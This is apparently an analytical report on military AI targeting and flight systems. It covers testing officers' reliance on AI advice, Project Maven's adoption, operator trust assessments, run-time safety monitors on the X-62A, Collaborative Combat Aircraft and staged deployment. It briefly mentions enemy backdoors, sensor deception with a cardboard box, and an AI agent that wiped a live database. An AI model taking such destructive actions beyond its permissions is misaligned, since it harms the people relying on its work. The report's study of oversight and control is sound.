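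The brigade officer who had an hour to review 40 proposed targets, four of them wrong, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and catches 70 per cent of wrong proposals. With time to check all 40, the officer would let through about one mistake. In an hour, the officer can check only 12. If those 12 are chosen at random and the rest are approved unread, about three mistakes get through. Training that raised the catch rate to 90 per cent would still let through about three. Using four officers or slowing the stream of proposals would reduce the number much more.

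A better interface could help more than training if it directed officers' attention to the proposals most likely to be wrong. It could flag those that rely on old records or on sources that disagree. If this placed three of the four mistakes among the 12 proposals the officer checks, about two mistakes would get through instead of three. The flags would help only if officers did not dismiss them, and officials reportedly dismissed warnings before the strike on the school in Minab.

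Santoro's argument is persuasive when the officer has only the system's information, but weaker when the officer has another source, such as a recent satellite image. His alternative also has problems. Operators who monitor the whole system need to know how its earlier decisions turned out, and in combat they often do not. Holding fire may be the best response to an unfamiliar situation, but the model may not detect that the situation is unfamiliar.

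Some former officials would remove people from certain decisions altogether. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 that machines can sometimes outperform human operators (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The formula supports removing people from tasks where the AI is extremely accurate and people often reject its correct advice. Lushenko also cites research in which teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But nobody should assume extreme accuracy for a targeting system whose performance in new conditions is unknown.

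The experiments partly support the hopeful reply, since the cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well and more information changed the Israeli participants' decisions. But none of these experiments combined serving personnel, a sustained wartime pace and advice with known errors. An assurance case should therefore assume that an officer catches errors only at the rate testers have measured at the expected pace, rather than rely only on a record that a person approved each target.

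Some concerns about speed would remain even if officers trusted AI exactly as much as its reliability warranted. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. An army using the AI could cause far more destruction even if every target were lawful and correctly identified and no one relied on the AI too much.

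### How to test reliance

To measure reliance, testers need AI proposals they already know to be right or wrong, including some with planted errors. They should record whether officers accept each proposal, how long officers take and which sources they open. Testers can then calculate separately how often officers accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones.

A good system makes few errors in a realistic test. If ten officers each review 40 proposals and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, they see only 40 wrong proposals between them. Suppose they reject 28 of these, or 70 per cent. The true rejection rate for wrong proposals could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent, and the range is wider if some officers are consistently better than others at spotting errors.

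Testers could plant more errors, but officers who notice them may become more suspicious than they would be in service. A test of simulated AI advice for trauma clinicians, described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), had the same problem. It needed enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that the clinicians stopped trusting the advice. Each clinician judged 12 cases, six of them with recommendations. To make the mistakes realistic, the researchers put the wrong recommendations in cases where the right treatment was hard to determine.

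A military test also needs errors that resemble the system's real ones. A school that an old database lists as a barracks is a much better test than a tank in the middle of a lake, which officers may easily reject. To measure under-reliance, testers should include proposals that look odd but are correct. They should also remove some real threats from the system's output, because people can rely too much on the system when it flags nothing. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of over-reliance, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

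Test results may also depend on whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave a first answer before receiving advice, so researchers could see who changed their mind. But committing to an answer may also make people more willing to defend it. If the real system shows its recommendation first, such a test could make officers look more independent than they will be in service. Testers could ask one group of officers for a first judgement and give a second group the advice immediately, as in service. A third group working without AI would show whether the system helps.

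The test should run at the pace expected in combat and last long enough for officers to get tired. Testers would also need to repeat at least part of it when the model changes. If a new version stops mistaking tractors for tanks but starts repeating outdated records, officers who have learned to watch for tractors will still be checking for the old mistake.

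## How does experience shape adoption, and who should decide what is trustworthy?

Few service members will take part in a controlled test of how much they rely on AI. Most will learn how far to rely on a system by using it, and many will start with a version that works badly. Special operations troops disconnected an early version of Project Maven's system, but a few years later an Army headquarters built its targeting around a successor.

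### The version that operators disconnected

In late 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithms to Somalia to find people and vehicles in drone video. Much of what the public knows about these years comes from Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software examined each video frame separately, so it might detect a vehicle in one frame and miss it in the next, making its labels flicker on and off. It also labelled everything it recognised, whether or not the analysts cared, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Other early errors included mistaking trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that the consequences were "fury and a lack of take up".

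The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts started using the software again, and during a live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

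Disconnecting the software and later returning to it were both reasonable. A detector that is wrong more often than right is a nuisance if it covers the screen with flickering labels. But if analysts can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, it may be worth having to find the one person in the bushes.

### How the XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven

The XVIII Airborne Corps is an Army headquarters in North Carolina that commands several divisions and deploys at short notice in a crisis. In 2020 it began Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers and developers worked on the Maven Smart System together. In an early trial, a program found a tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it as the target, and the system alerted a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the tank as decommissioned, while Army Times' *This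 system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes it as inflatable. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first experiment did not go especially well.

DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023) describes the Scarlet Dragon series as a bottom-up effort by soldiers. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), the fullest public account, describes a larger role for senior officials. A deputy secretary of defense had created the Maven team and given it a budget. The corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, protected the experiments and judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets, not by whether it met software milestones.

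Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a change helped. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. Sometimes several companies competed on the same task. Their engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Another company ran continuous testing. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

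Soldiers were sceptical at first, and one said that AI for artillery didn't work. Even after they accepted the system as a whole, they still rejected parts of it. When they noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators disabled algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed another weakness. The corps had sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces, but the vision models were not suited to snow or tanks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. By May the corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine. Kraus reports that Maven helped it share 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The exercises have continued,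 and soldiers were still sharing targeting data through Maven in December 2025 (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*).

The exercises probably contributed to the difference between Somalia and the corps, but the corps also had later models, software designed around its own procedures and a general who wanted the project to succeed. Probasco also chose to study a success. A unit that followed the same method without success would be less likely to attract a case study.

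The 90-day cycle has a more serious limit as a way of making a system trustworthy, because it depends on soldiers noticing problems. Developers fix what soldiers complain about, such as flickering labels, clumsy screens and poor results in bad weather. Errors that nobody notices can remain even as the system becomes steadily more pleasant to use.

### What the reported gains compare

Members of the corps and outside researchers have reported very large gains in speed and staffing, but each figure uses a different baseline:

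| Reported gain | Who reported it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| A targeting decision in one hour, down from as many as five | Colonel O'Callaghan, 2021 | An unspecified earlier process |
| A target passed on in under one minute, down from 743 | Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, 2024 | The corps' first exercise, in 2020 |
| About 20 people in the targeting cell, down from more than 2,000 | Probasco, 2024 | The American cell for urgent targets in Iraq in 2003 |

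Cogbill's figure in Army Times compares the corps with its own first attempt, which took more than 12 hours. If O'Callaghan was timing the same process for his figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first attempt with Maven was slower than the method Maven was supposed to replace. But the two officers may well have timed different steps. Either way, a fast transfer of target data does not show that anyone checked the target properly.

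The staffing comparison is the most widely repeated. Probasco found that the corps, with 20 people, could match the performance of the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. But the 2003 cell was fighting a real war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets. The 20 people presumably do not include the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build and maintain the system. Probasco's team observed an exercise and received data from the corps under a formal agreement, but did not publish how many targets either cell got wrong. CSIS later repeated the comparison, as did Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but both relied on Probasco's study and so do not confirm it independently.

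Some of the saving came from giving people less to do. Manson found that people had been involved at six points in the targeting process. Software was taking over three of them, and at a fourth a person only supervised. The corps hopes to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work and one person made each decision, that person would have 72 seconds to make it. If two people had to agree on each decision, each person would have 36 seconds per decision.

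### GenAI.mil and the trouble with counting users

As Maven spread, its user count became a common measure of its success. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimated that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on a claim by Palantir, which builds the software, that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon's own count was more than 50,000.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, serves a much larger group. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, said that 80,000 people were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. That is about 43 per cent of the department's 3.5 million personnel (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). The counts appear to cover commercial tools in general, so they may include people who did not use GenAI.mil.

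This rapid growth shows that staff can access the tools and are willing to try them, but not how well they use them. If each of the 1.5 million users asked one question and 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, the department would have 75,000 wrong answers. The user count would be the same whether staff caught all of them or none.

A usage count can also fall for good reasons. When soldiers disabled Maven algorithms that had become less accurate, their reliance was calibrated, but the drop in use would have looked like a setback on a chart. Because usage helps decide funding, project managers also have a reason to discourage people from switching a system off.

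User counts also do not measure military value. As an example of a benefit, Michael cited a report to Congress that would take five hours with AI instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both are anecdotes from officials who favour the technology, and neither official offered an independent check of the reports' quality.

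Even if the tool does save 195 hours per report, the benefit is modest. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, so saving that much time on each would free 273,000 hours. That is the work of roughly 130 full-time employees, a tiny share of the department's workforce. Nor would time saved on reports show commanders whether a chatbot improves a battle plan.

*Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, describes how a field artillery brigade compared targeting plans from an AI tool called CamoGPT with plans that people had made. The brigade wanted to know whether the tool saved time and improved the reasoning behind the plans. Comparisons like this can show whether a tool helps, especially if the judges don't know which plans came from the machine.

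### Three definitions of trust

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group, argues that the Pentagon has not settled who defines "trustworthy". Plummer writes in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025) that this choice determines what the department will pay for.

If engineers and programme managers define what is trustworthy, Plummer expects them to emphasise technical assurance. Money would go to laboratory tests, secure software and protection against tampered data. He thinks the resulting systems would be secure but brittle, or would never be ready to field.

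Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would look for explainable outputs, human approval and compatibility with allies' systems. Plummer considers these goals important but suspects the spending would do more to establish blame after a failure than to help troops win.

Operators would judge a system by whether units adopt it. Under that definition, the department would spend more on interfaces, repeated field trials, data for tactical missions and performance in bad conditions. Plummer wants this definition to be decisive and the others to support it, because operators are the ones who must choose in the moment between the new tool and a laminated checklist.

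He proposes that Congress require an "operator trust assessment" before an AI system enters production or operational use. Operators would assess the system early in its development and again as it changed. The head of the Chief Digital and AI Office would settle conflicts between the definitions and report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Units would also get money and authority to try out systems in the field and give feedback straight to vendors.

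To show that trust can be measured, Plummer suggests four questions. The table adds what operators could judge well and what they might miss:

| Plummer's question, in short | What operators can judge | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work with poor or interrupted communications? | Whether it freezes or loses their work | Missing data that leave no gap on the screen |
| Does it reduce mental workload? | Whether the task feels easier | Whether the lost effort was the checking that caught errors |
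| Can units connect it to other command post systems without an engineer? | Whether the connection works | Whether it brings in false or outdated records |
| Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? | How it behaves after an obvious failure | Failures that look like normal output |

These are good questions, and testers could answer most of them by observation instead of asking people how they feel. But none of them covers how often the system is right, so a targeting system could do well on all four and still recommend the wrong buildings.

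### What operators see and what they miss

Plummer is right that operators notice problems that engineers can overlook. A detector that finds a vehicle in 80 per cent of video frames might do well in a laboratory test that scores each frame separately, but an analyst watching the video sees a label that keeps blinking. Operators also know things about a mission that are not in the training data. CSIS's *Help Wanted* gives the example of an algorithm that recognises Russian tanks very accurately but is unsuitable for an operation in which an ally drives Russian tanks.

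His evidence that the present system ignores operators is weaker. He mentions radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field, but he does not name them, so readers cannot check the claim. He also writes that programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators. But formal operational testing requires typical users, although many smaller AI tools may never reach that stage.

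The main weakness of operators' judgement is that it rests on a small and selective sample. Suppose a system makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, and ten operators each use it for 50 cases in an exercise. Each operator has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such error, and there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the ten sees one. In that case, all ten could truthfully report that they had never seen the system make a disastrous error.

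Operators may also fail to recognise an error. Someone who approves a target on a screen often doesn't learn who was in the building, and the civilians harmed by a mistake have no part in the assessment. Operators also would not notice a backdoor planted by an enemy until the enemy used it. They can't rely on the software's confidence score either, because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, a classifier can report high confidence in a mistake.

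Liking a system can make these problems worse. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". According to GZERO Media (2026), he could see little of why the software had flagged each target. His change of mind would have counted as a success in an operator trust assessment. That may have been correct if the proposals were nearly always right, but his enthusiasm doesn't show whether they were. In the experiments on reliance, the trust that people reported likewise did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

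Rank could also distort the answers. According to Army Times, Kurilla told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". A captain who thinks a system is poor may hesitate to say so when the commanding general has championed it and the vendor's engineer works nearby. Anonymous answers would help, as would asking units that had no part in developing the system.

### A veto for operators

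Plummer has a good reply to most of this. His assessment would supplement the other tests, and he wrote that officials should weigh it against criteria such as cybersecurity and operational testing. A month later, in *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) went further and argued that no AI system should help to select or strike targets until an independent team had actively tried to break it. He also wanted standard tests against deception, electronic warfare and cyberattack. Operators can help by trying to defeat a system as well as by judging it. In one test he cites, marines inside a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them.

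On this reading, operators could veto a system that is unusable under stress, but their approval would not be enough to field one that had failed a security test or made too many errors. The objection that operators miss rare errors would then be much weaker, because someone else would be looking for them.

Plummer's wording could allow a weaker arrangement, though, in which a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. He calls operators' trust the "decisive standard" and speaks of weighing it against other criteria. If a review board averaged a 9 out of 10 from operators with a 3 from the team that attacked the system, the system would get a respectable 6. Congress could prevent this by requiring a system to pass each assessment separately.

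A veto could also end a program too early. If the operators in Somalia had held one in 2017, they would probably have used it, and with good reason. If their decision had been final, Maven might have ended before it became useful. Plummer's repeated assessments would reduce this risk, since a rejected system could return after the developers had fixed it. The assessments would also have to let operators withdraw their approval when an update made the system worse.

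His choice of who should decide is harder to defend. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the adoption of AI, so its head has a reason to treat enthusiasm as proof that a system is trustworthy. The operational test office doesn't have that incentive and already works with typical users, but it would need more staff to take on the job.

Whoever runs the assessment could ask operators when they would switch the system off, as the corps' soldiers switched off their failing algorithms. Testers could then check whether accuracy falls in those conditions, and whether it also falls in others no operator mentioned.

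## Which military AI systems have been introduced in stages?

The US Air Force has built a test programme around the idea that operators can decide in advance when they would switch a system off. The programme uses the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that experimental software can fly while pilots sit aboard, ready to take over. AI programs called agents, which learned to fly largely by trial and error in simulation, have controlled it since December 2022. The Air Force is also introducing uncrewed jets in stages. These jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are meant to fly with crewed fighters. The Pentagon promises a phased approach for Agent Network, its AI tool for battle management. There is a fair amount of public evidence about the stages for the X-62A, less for the uncrewed jets and almost none for Agent Network.

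### From simulator to dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA held a simulated dogfighting contest between eight teams, and the winning agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which built the simulation. But nobody had yet trained the agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Such an agent might win by risking a collision that a human pilot would not accept.

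DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft next, but it went straight to the X-62A, which saved at least a year, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A already carried a safety pilot and had a proven system for taking control away from experimental software, which made skipping a stage less risky.

Shield AI was one of the four companies and laboratories whose agents flew. According to its case study, *Autonomy for the World*, its agents had to win more than 90 per cent of the fights in which they attacked and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those in which they defended before engineers tested them with real aircraft hardware. Public accounts of military AI rarely give numerical thresholds like these. Shield AI ran millions of simulated dogfights a day, so it could measure these rates very precisely, but only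 against simulated opponents.

On the first flights, from 1 to 16 December 2022, the opponents were still simulated. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights for two research programmes, one on dogfighting and one on combat beyond visual range. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the dogfighting programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. On early flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively before firing its simulated gun. Engineers added a rule that tied closing speed to distance and retrained the agent. Shield AI says these changes made it safer and more precise.

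In September 2023 the agents faced a crewed F-16. They began with defensive manoeuvres to show they could fly safely, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. By then the dogfighting programme had made 21 test flights in ten months.

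DARPA also studied whether pilots trusted the agents. Researchers in Iowa fitted training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses as an indirect measure of their trust. A calm pilot may trust the agent for good reasons or may have stopped paying attention.

### A fixed safety system around changing agents

A separate system keeps the X-62A safe even if its AI agent flies badly. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it upgraded the jet to carry AI. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school rated every test as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

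*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis of an experiment designed for aircraft of this kind, lists other precautions. The experiment was to take place only in clear weather, between a fixed minimum and maximum altitude, in planned scenarios, and within a flight envelope smaller than the aircraft's own.

With these protections in place, engineers could change the agents quickly. In December 2022 they swapped one agent for another in minutes and could fly an updated one within hours. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), an interview with Shield AI, reports that the team changed more than 30,000 of those lines in one four-week period, along with up to 8 million internal values in each agent.

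The evidence for safety still applied after these changes because most of it concerned the limits and the system that enforced them, but the evidence about how well the agents fought no longer did. Even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still have been as high as about 13 per cent of flights. That calculation also assumes that all 21 flights tested the same system, but they tested many different versions.

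Officials said that during the dogfights, safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. This seems to conflict with Josh Wallin's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, in which test pilots shut the program off because of its novel manoeuvres, but Wallin may have been describing earlier flights. The statement covers only the pilots' switch, and there appears to be no public count of how often the automatic system disconnected an agent. Such a count would show how often the agents came close to a limit.

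Officials also withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. His point is fair for a project about flying safely, but outsiders can't tell whether agents that won 90 per cent of their simulated fights did similarly well in the air.

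### Flights since 2024

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then the U.S. Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A while AI agents flew it against a simulated threat. The Air Force reported that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The flight was good publicity, but later work produced more useful evidence.

One project tested a gentler way to enforce limits. The existing safety system takes all control away from the agent, which interrupts the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that instead mixes the pilot's command with a prepared escape manoeuvre:

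command sent to the jet = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

The value of λ is 0 when the jet is well within its limits, rises as the jet approaches a limit, and can reach 1, which overrides the pilot completely. The software sets λ by continually predicting what would happen if the jet began its escape immediately. For example, if the altitude floor is 10,000 feet and a diving jet could level out at 10,300 feet, the safety margin is 300 feet, even if the jet is still at 14,000.

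The software kept the jet within its limits in all 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The pilot was human, so the flights did not test the software with a learned agent, but the method does not depend on who gives the commands. It requires an accurate mathematical model of the system it controls, and engineers have one for the F-16, but no such model exists for a battle.

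In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project in which AI agents tried to evade simulated missiles. The best of several dozen agents advanced from simple to more realistic simulations, according to Aerospace America. Students then sat in a simulator and watched the manoeuvres they would experience in the air. At least five agents were then tested in about half a dozen real flights. The crew took over when an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

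The agents mostly flew as expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose towards the jet's underside, whereas a pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick. The manoeuvre lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the aircraft, and they agreed that it did. They did not try to measure how many missiles an agent could evade.

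*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the X-62A flights had until then lacked real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the school addressed the first gap by letting agents use live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Even if no attempts failed, that is two short of the 29 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent. Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the next upgrade will add a radar and modern data links.

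These stages led to more tests but not to a fielded weapon. In 2024 the school's commandant said there was no way to certify for flight an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The Pentagon's December 2024 manual on operational testing also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is used to train many of these agents.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Kendall has said the dogfighting programme contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Neither has a cockpit, so nobody aboard can take over from the AI. Kendall did not expect pilots to take over in combat even if they were aboard, because a person takes a few tenths of a second to react and an AI reacts much faster.

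The Air Force divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy handles the basics of flying, and mission autonomy, the part closer to an X-62A agent, directs the aircraft during a mission. The Air Force tested basic flight first and then added more difficult tasks:

| Date | Step | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A makes its first flight | The aircraft can fly |
| February 2026 | Both types fly with mission software | The software can direct the aircraft under supervision |
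| February 2026 | The YFQ-44A begins tests with inert weapons | The aircraft can carry weapons safely |
| April 2026 | Operators fly the YFQ-44A | Military crews can prepare and command it |
| December 2026 (reported) | A YFQ-42 launches an air-to-air missile | The aircraft can release a weapon from its internal bay |

UAS Vision's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* gives the date of the first flight. Army Recognition reported that the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours in February with mission software from Collins Aerospace. The YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a flight, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*. The Air Force can therefore change the mission software without replacing the aircraft, much as engineers did with the X-62A. But each combination of aircraft and software needs its own tests. If six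 companies' software had to work on both aircraft, there would be 12 combinations, and an update to the software or the aircraft could affect several of them.

In April the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes the unit's members as operators rather than engineers or test pilots. They are starting to develop tactics and procedures for the aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). Unlike the first Maven analysts, who received software designed without them, these crews are giving their views while the developers can still change the aircraft. However, this step overlaps with developmental testing instead of following it.

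The most serious known failure came on 6 April, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and announced on 21 May that flights had resumed. The autopilot is part of the flight software, so the crash reveals little about the AI that directs missions, but it shows that introducing AI carefully does not protect an aircraft from more ordinary software faults.

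Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force said the response supported the service's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. This makes sense for an uncrewed aircraft on a test range, where a failure costs money but doesn't kill a pilot. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) likewise recommended that test safety rules account for the different risk to people. But Aviation Today (2026) pointed out that a crash can halt testing if there are only a few expensive prototypes. Unlike a failed simulation, which a developer can restart immediately, the YFQ-42A stayed on the ground for weeks.

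In June the Air Force awarded production contracts for both types, months ahead of schedule. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reports that the Air Force said the aircraft had already met rigorous mission requirements. Neither those requirements nor the results appear to be public. The Air Force bought the mission software separately. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counts six companies selected for it, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with three other firms. Either way, the Air Force committed to building the aircraft before it had chosen the software to direct them.

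That order could be sensible if the first aircraft do only simple tasks and get more authority as the software improves, but it is risky if the production schedule determines when the software has to be ready. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the Air Force was planning for at least 500 aircraft by 2032. On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported a missile launch, which is progress with the aircraft but is not, by itself, evidence that the mission software can tell which aircraft to shoot at.

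### Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is meant to give commanders options within seconds. CDAO, the Chief Digital and AI Office, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The announcement, Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, makes firm promises about testing and control. By early December, little seemed to be public about how the department would keep them:

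| Promise | What appears to be public |
|---|---|
| "Rigorous testing" throughout development and fielding | No test plan, pass marks or results |
| Operational evaluation | No account of who will evaluate it, or under what conditions |
| Commanders in charge of every decision | No measure of how often they catch a bad option |
| A phased approach | An agent framework first, then targeting agents within the first year |

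The last row, which comes from a short entry on the office's website, is the closest thing to a public staging plan. The entry gives the order of delivery and a deadline, but not what the framework has to demonstrate before targeting agents go into use. Nothing in it would delay the targeting agents if the framework performed badly in month ten.

The Air Force published the order of the X-62A's tests, the number of flights and some of the safety limits, but kept its win-loss record secret. The Pentagon could publish similar information about Agent Network without telling an enemy how to deceive it. A classified test plan may well exist, and there are good reasons not to publish a targeting tool's weaknesses.

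Even with a plan, testers would have trouble producing the evidence it promises. According to Richard and colleagues, testers can already use some of the methods for producing it, but nobody has validated others for agentic systems, and some gaps have no candidate method. The number of agents is another problem, because an office can't hold an agent at an early stage if it doesn't know the agent exists. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told reporters that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

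### Why advice is harder to stage than flight

Engineers could keep the X-62A safe without understanding its AI agents, because instruments can measure altitude, speed and distance. A pilot could also take over and return the aircraft to a safe state by flying straight and level. Everyone aboard could see within seconds whether the takeover had worked.

Advice has none of these advantages. Suppose Agent Network recommends a strike on a bridge and leaves out a report that ambulances use it. No instrument detects that omission, and people may discover it weeks later or never. Switching the tool off doesn't undo the recommendation's influence either, because the commander has already read it and the staff may not have prepared an alternative.

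An officer could act as a kind of safety pilot, but the job is harder because an officer who sees the battle mainly through Agent Network's summaries has no independent view of what they omit, whereas a pilot can feel a dive and look out of the window. The officer's presence is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a test pilot's, unless the officer has other sources and enough time to use them.

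Software can enforce some limits on an advisory tool. Defense One cites a company whose agent wiped a live database, which the company could have prevented by denying the agent permission to delete anything. Developers could similarly stop Agent Network from sending orders. But its purpose is to give commanders options, and its most dangerous errors would be in those options, which developers can't block without defeating that purpose.

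The same difficulty will affect aircraft as they take on more of a mission. The X-62A's limits can prevent a collision, but they aren't a way to tell whether the other aircraft is hostile. DARPA's team also checked that agents obeyed rules on weapons zones and clear lines of fire, which a computer can check mostly with geometry. Identifying an enemy requires judgement from incomplete information, much as Agent Network's recommendations do. The X-62A's record therefore does little to support letting learned agents choose targets, although it is a good argument for letting them fly.

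Advisory tools are easier to stage in one respect. A headquarters can run one on live data without showing its output to decision-makers, so its mistakes do no harm. The tool could work through hundreds of real situations in the time the X-62A needs for a few flights, but finding out which of its recommendations were right would be slow.

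## How could a staged deployment be designed?

An army that introduces a target-recommendation tool in stages has to decide what the tool may do at each stage, where it may do it, and what evidence would justify going further. Software engineers have proposed similar stages for less dangerous work. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep computer services running, recommends starting an agent on past incidents, then letting it watch live alerts without changing anything, and only later letting it act within narrow limits. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) adds a mode in which people review every result before they move to checking samples. The general approach suits a target-recommendation tool, although there is no public sign that anyone has validated it in a military headquarters.

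Suppose the tool is the brigade's program that combines drone video with radar and recommends vehicles to strike. At first, it recommends strikes only on enemy armoured vehicles in open country, by day and in clear weather. Recommending a strike on something that is not a valid military target counts as a serious error. An officer approves every strike at all five stages, because without that approval, the tool and its missiles would be an autonomous weapon.

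| Stage | What the tool may do | Operating envelope | Evidence for entry | Who decides on entry | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing; testers run it on recordings | Armoured vehicles, open country, clear days | Hidden recordings with known answers are ready | Programme office | A serious error: developers fix it and testers use fresh cases |
| Shadow running | Nothing; decision-makers do not see its output | The same, on one brigade's live data | No serious error in 299 replayed cases | Operational test agency | A serious error |
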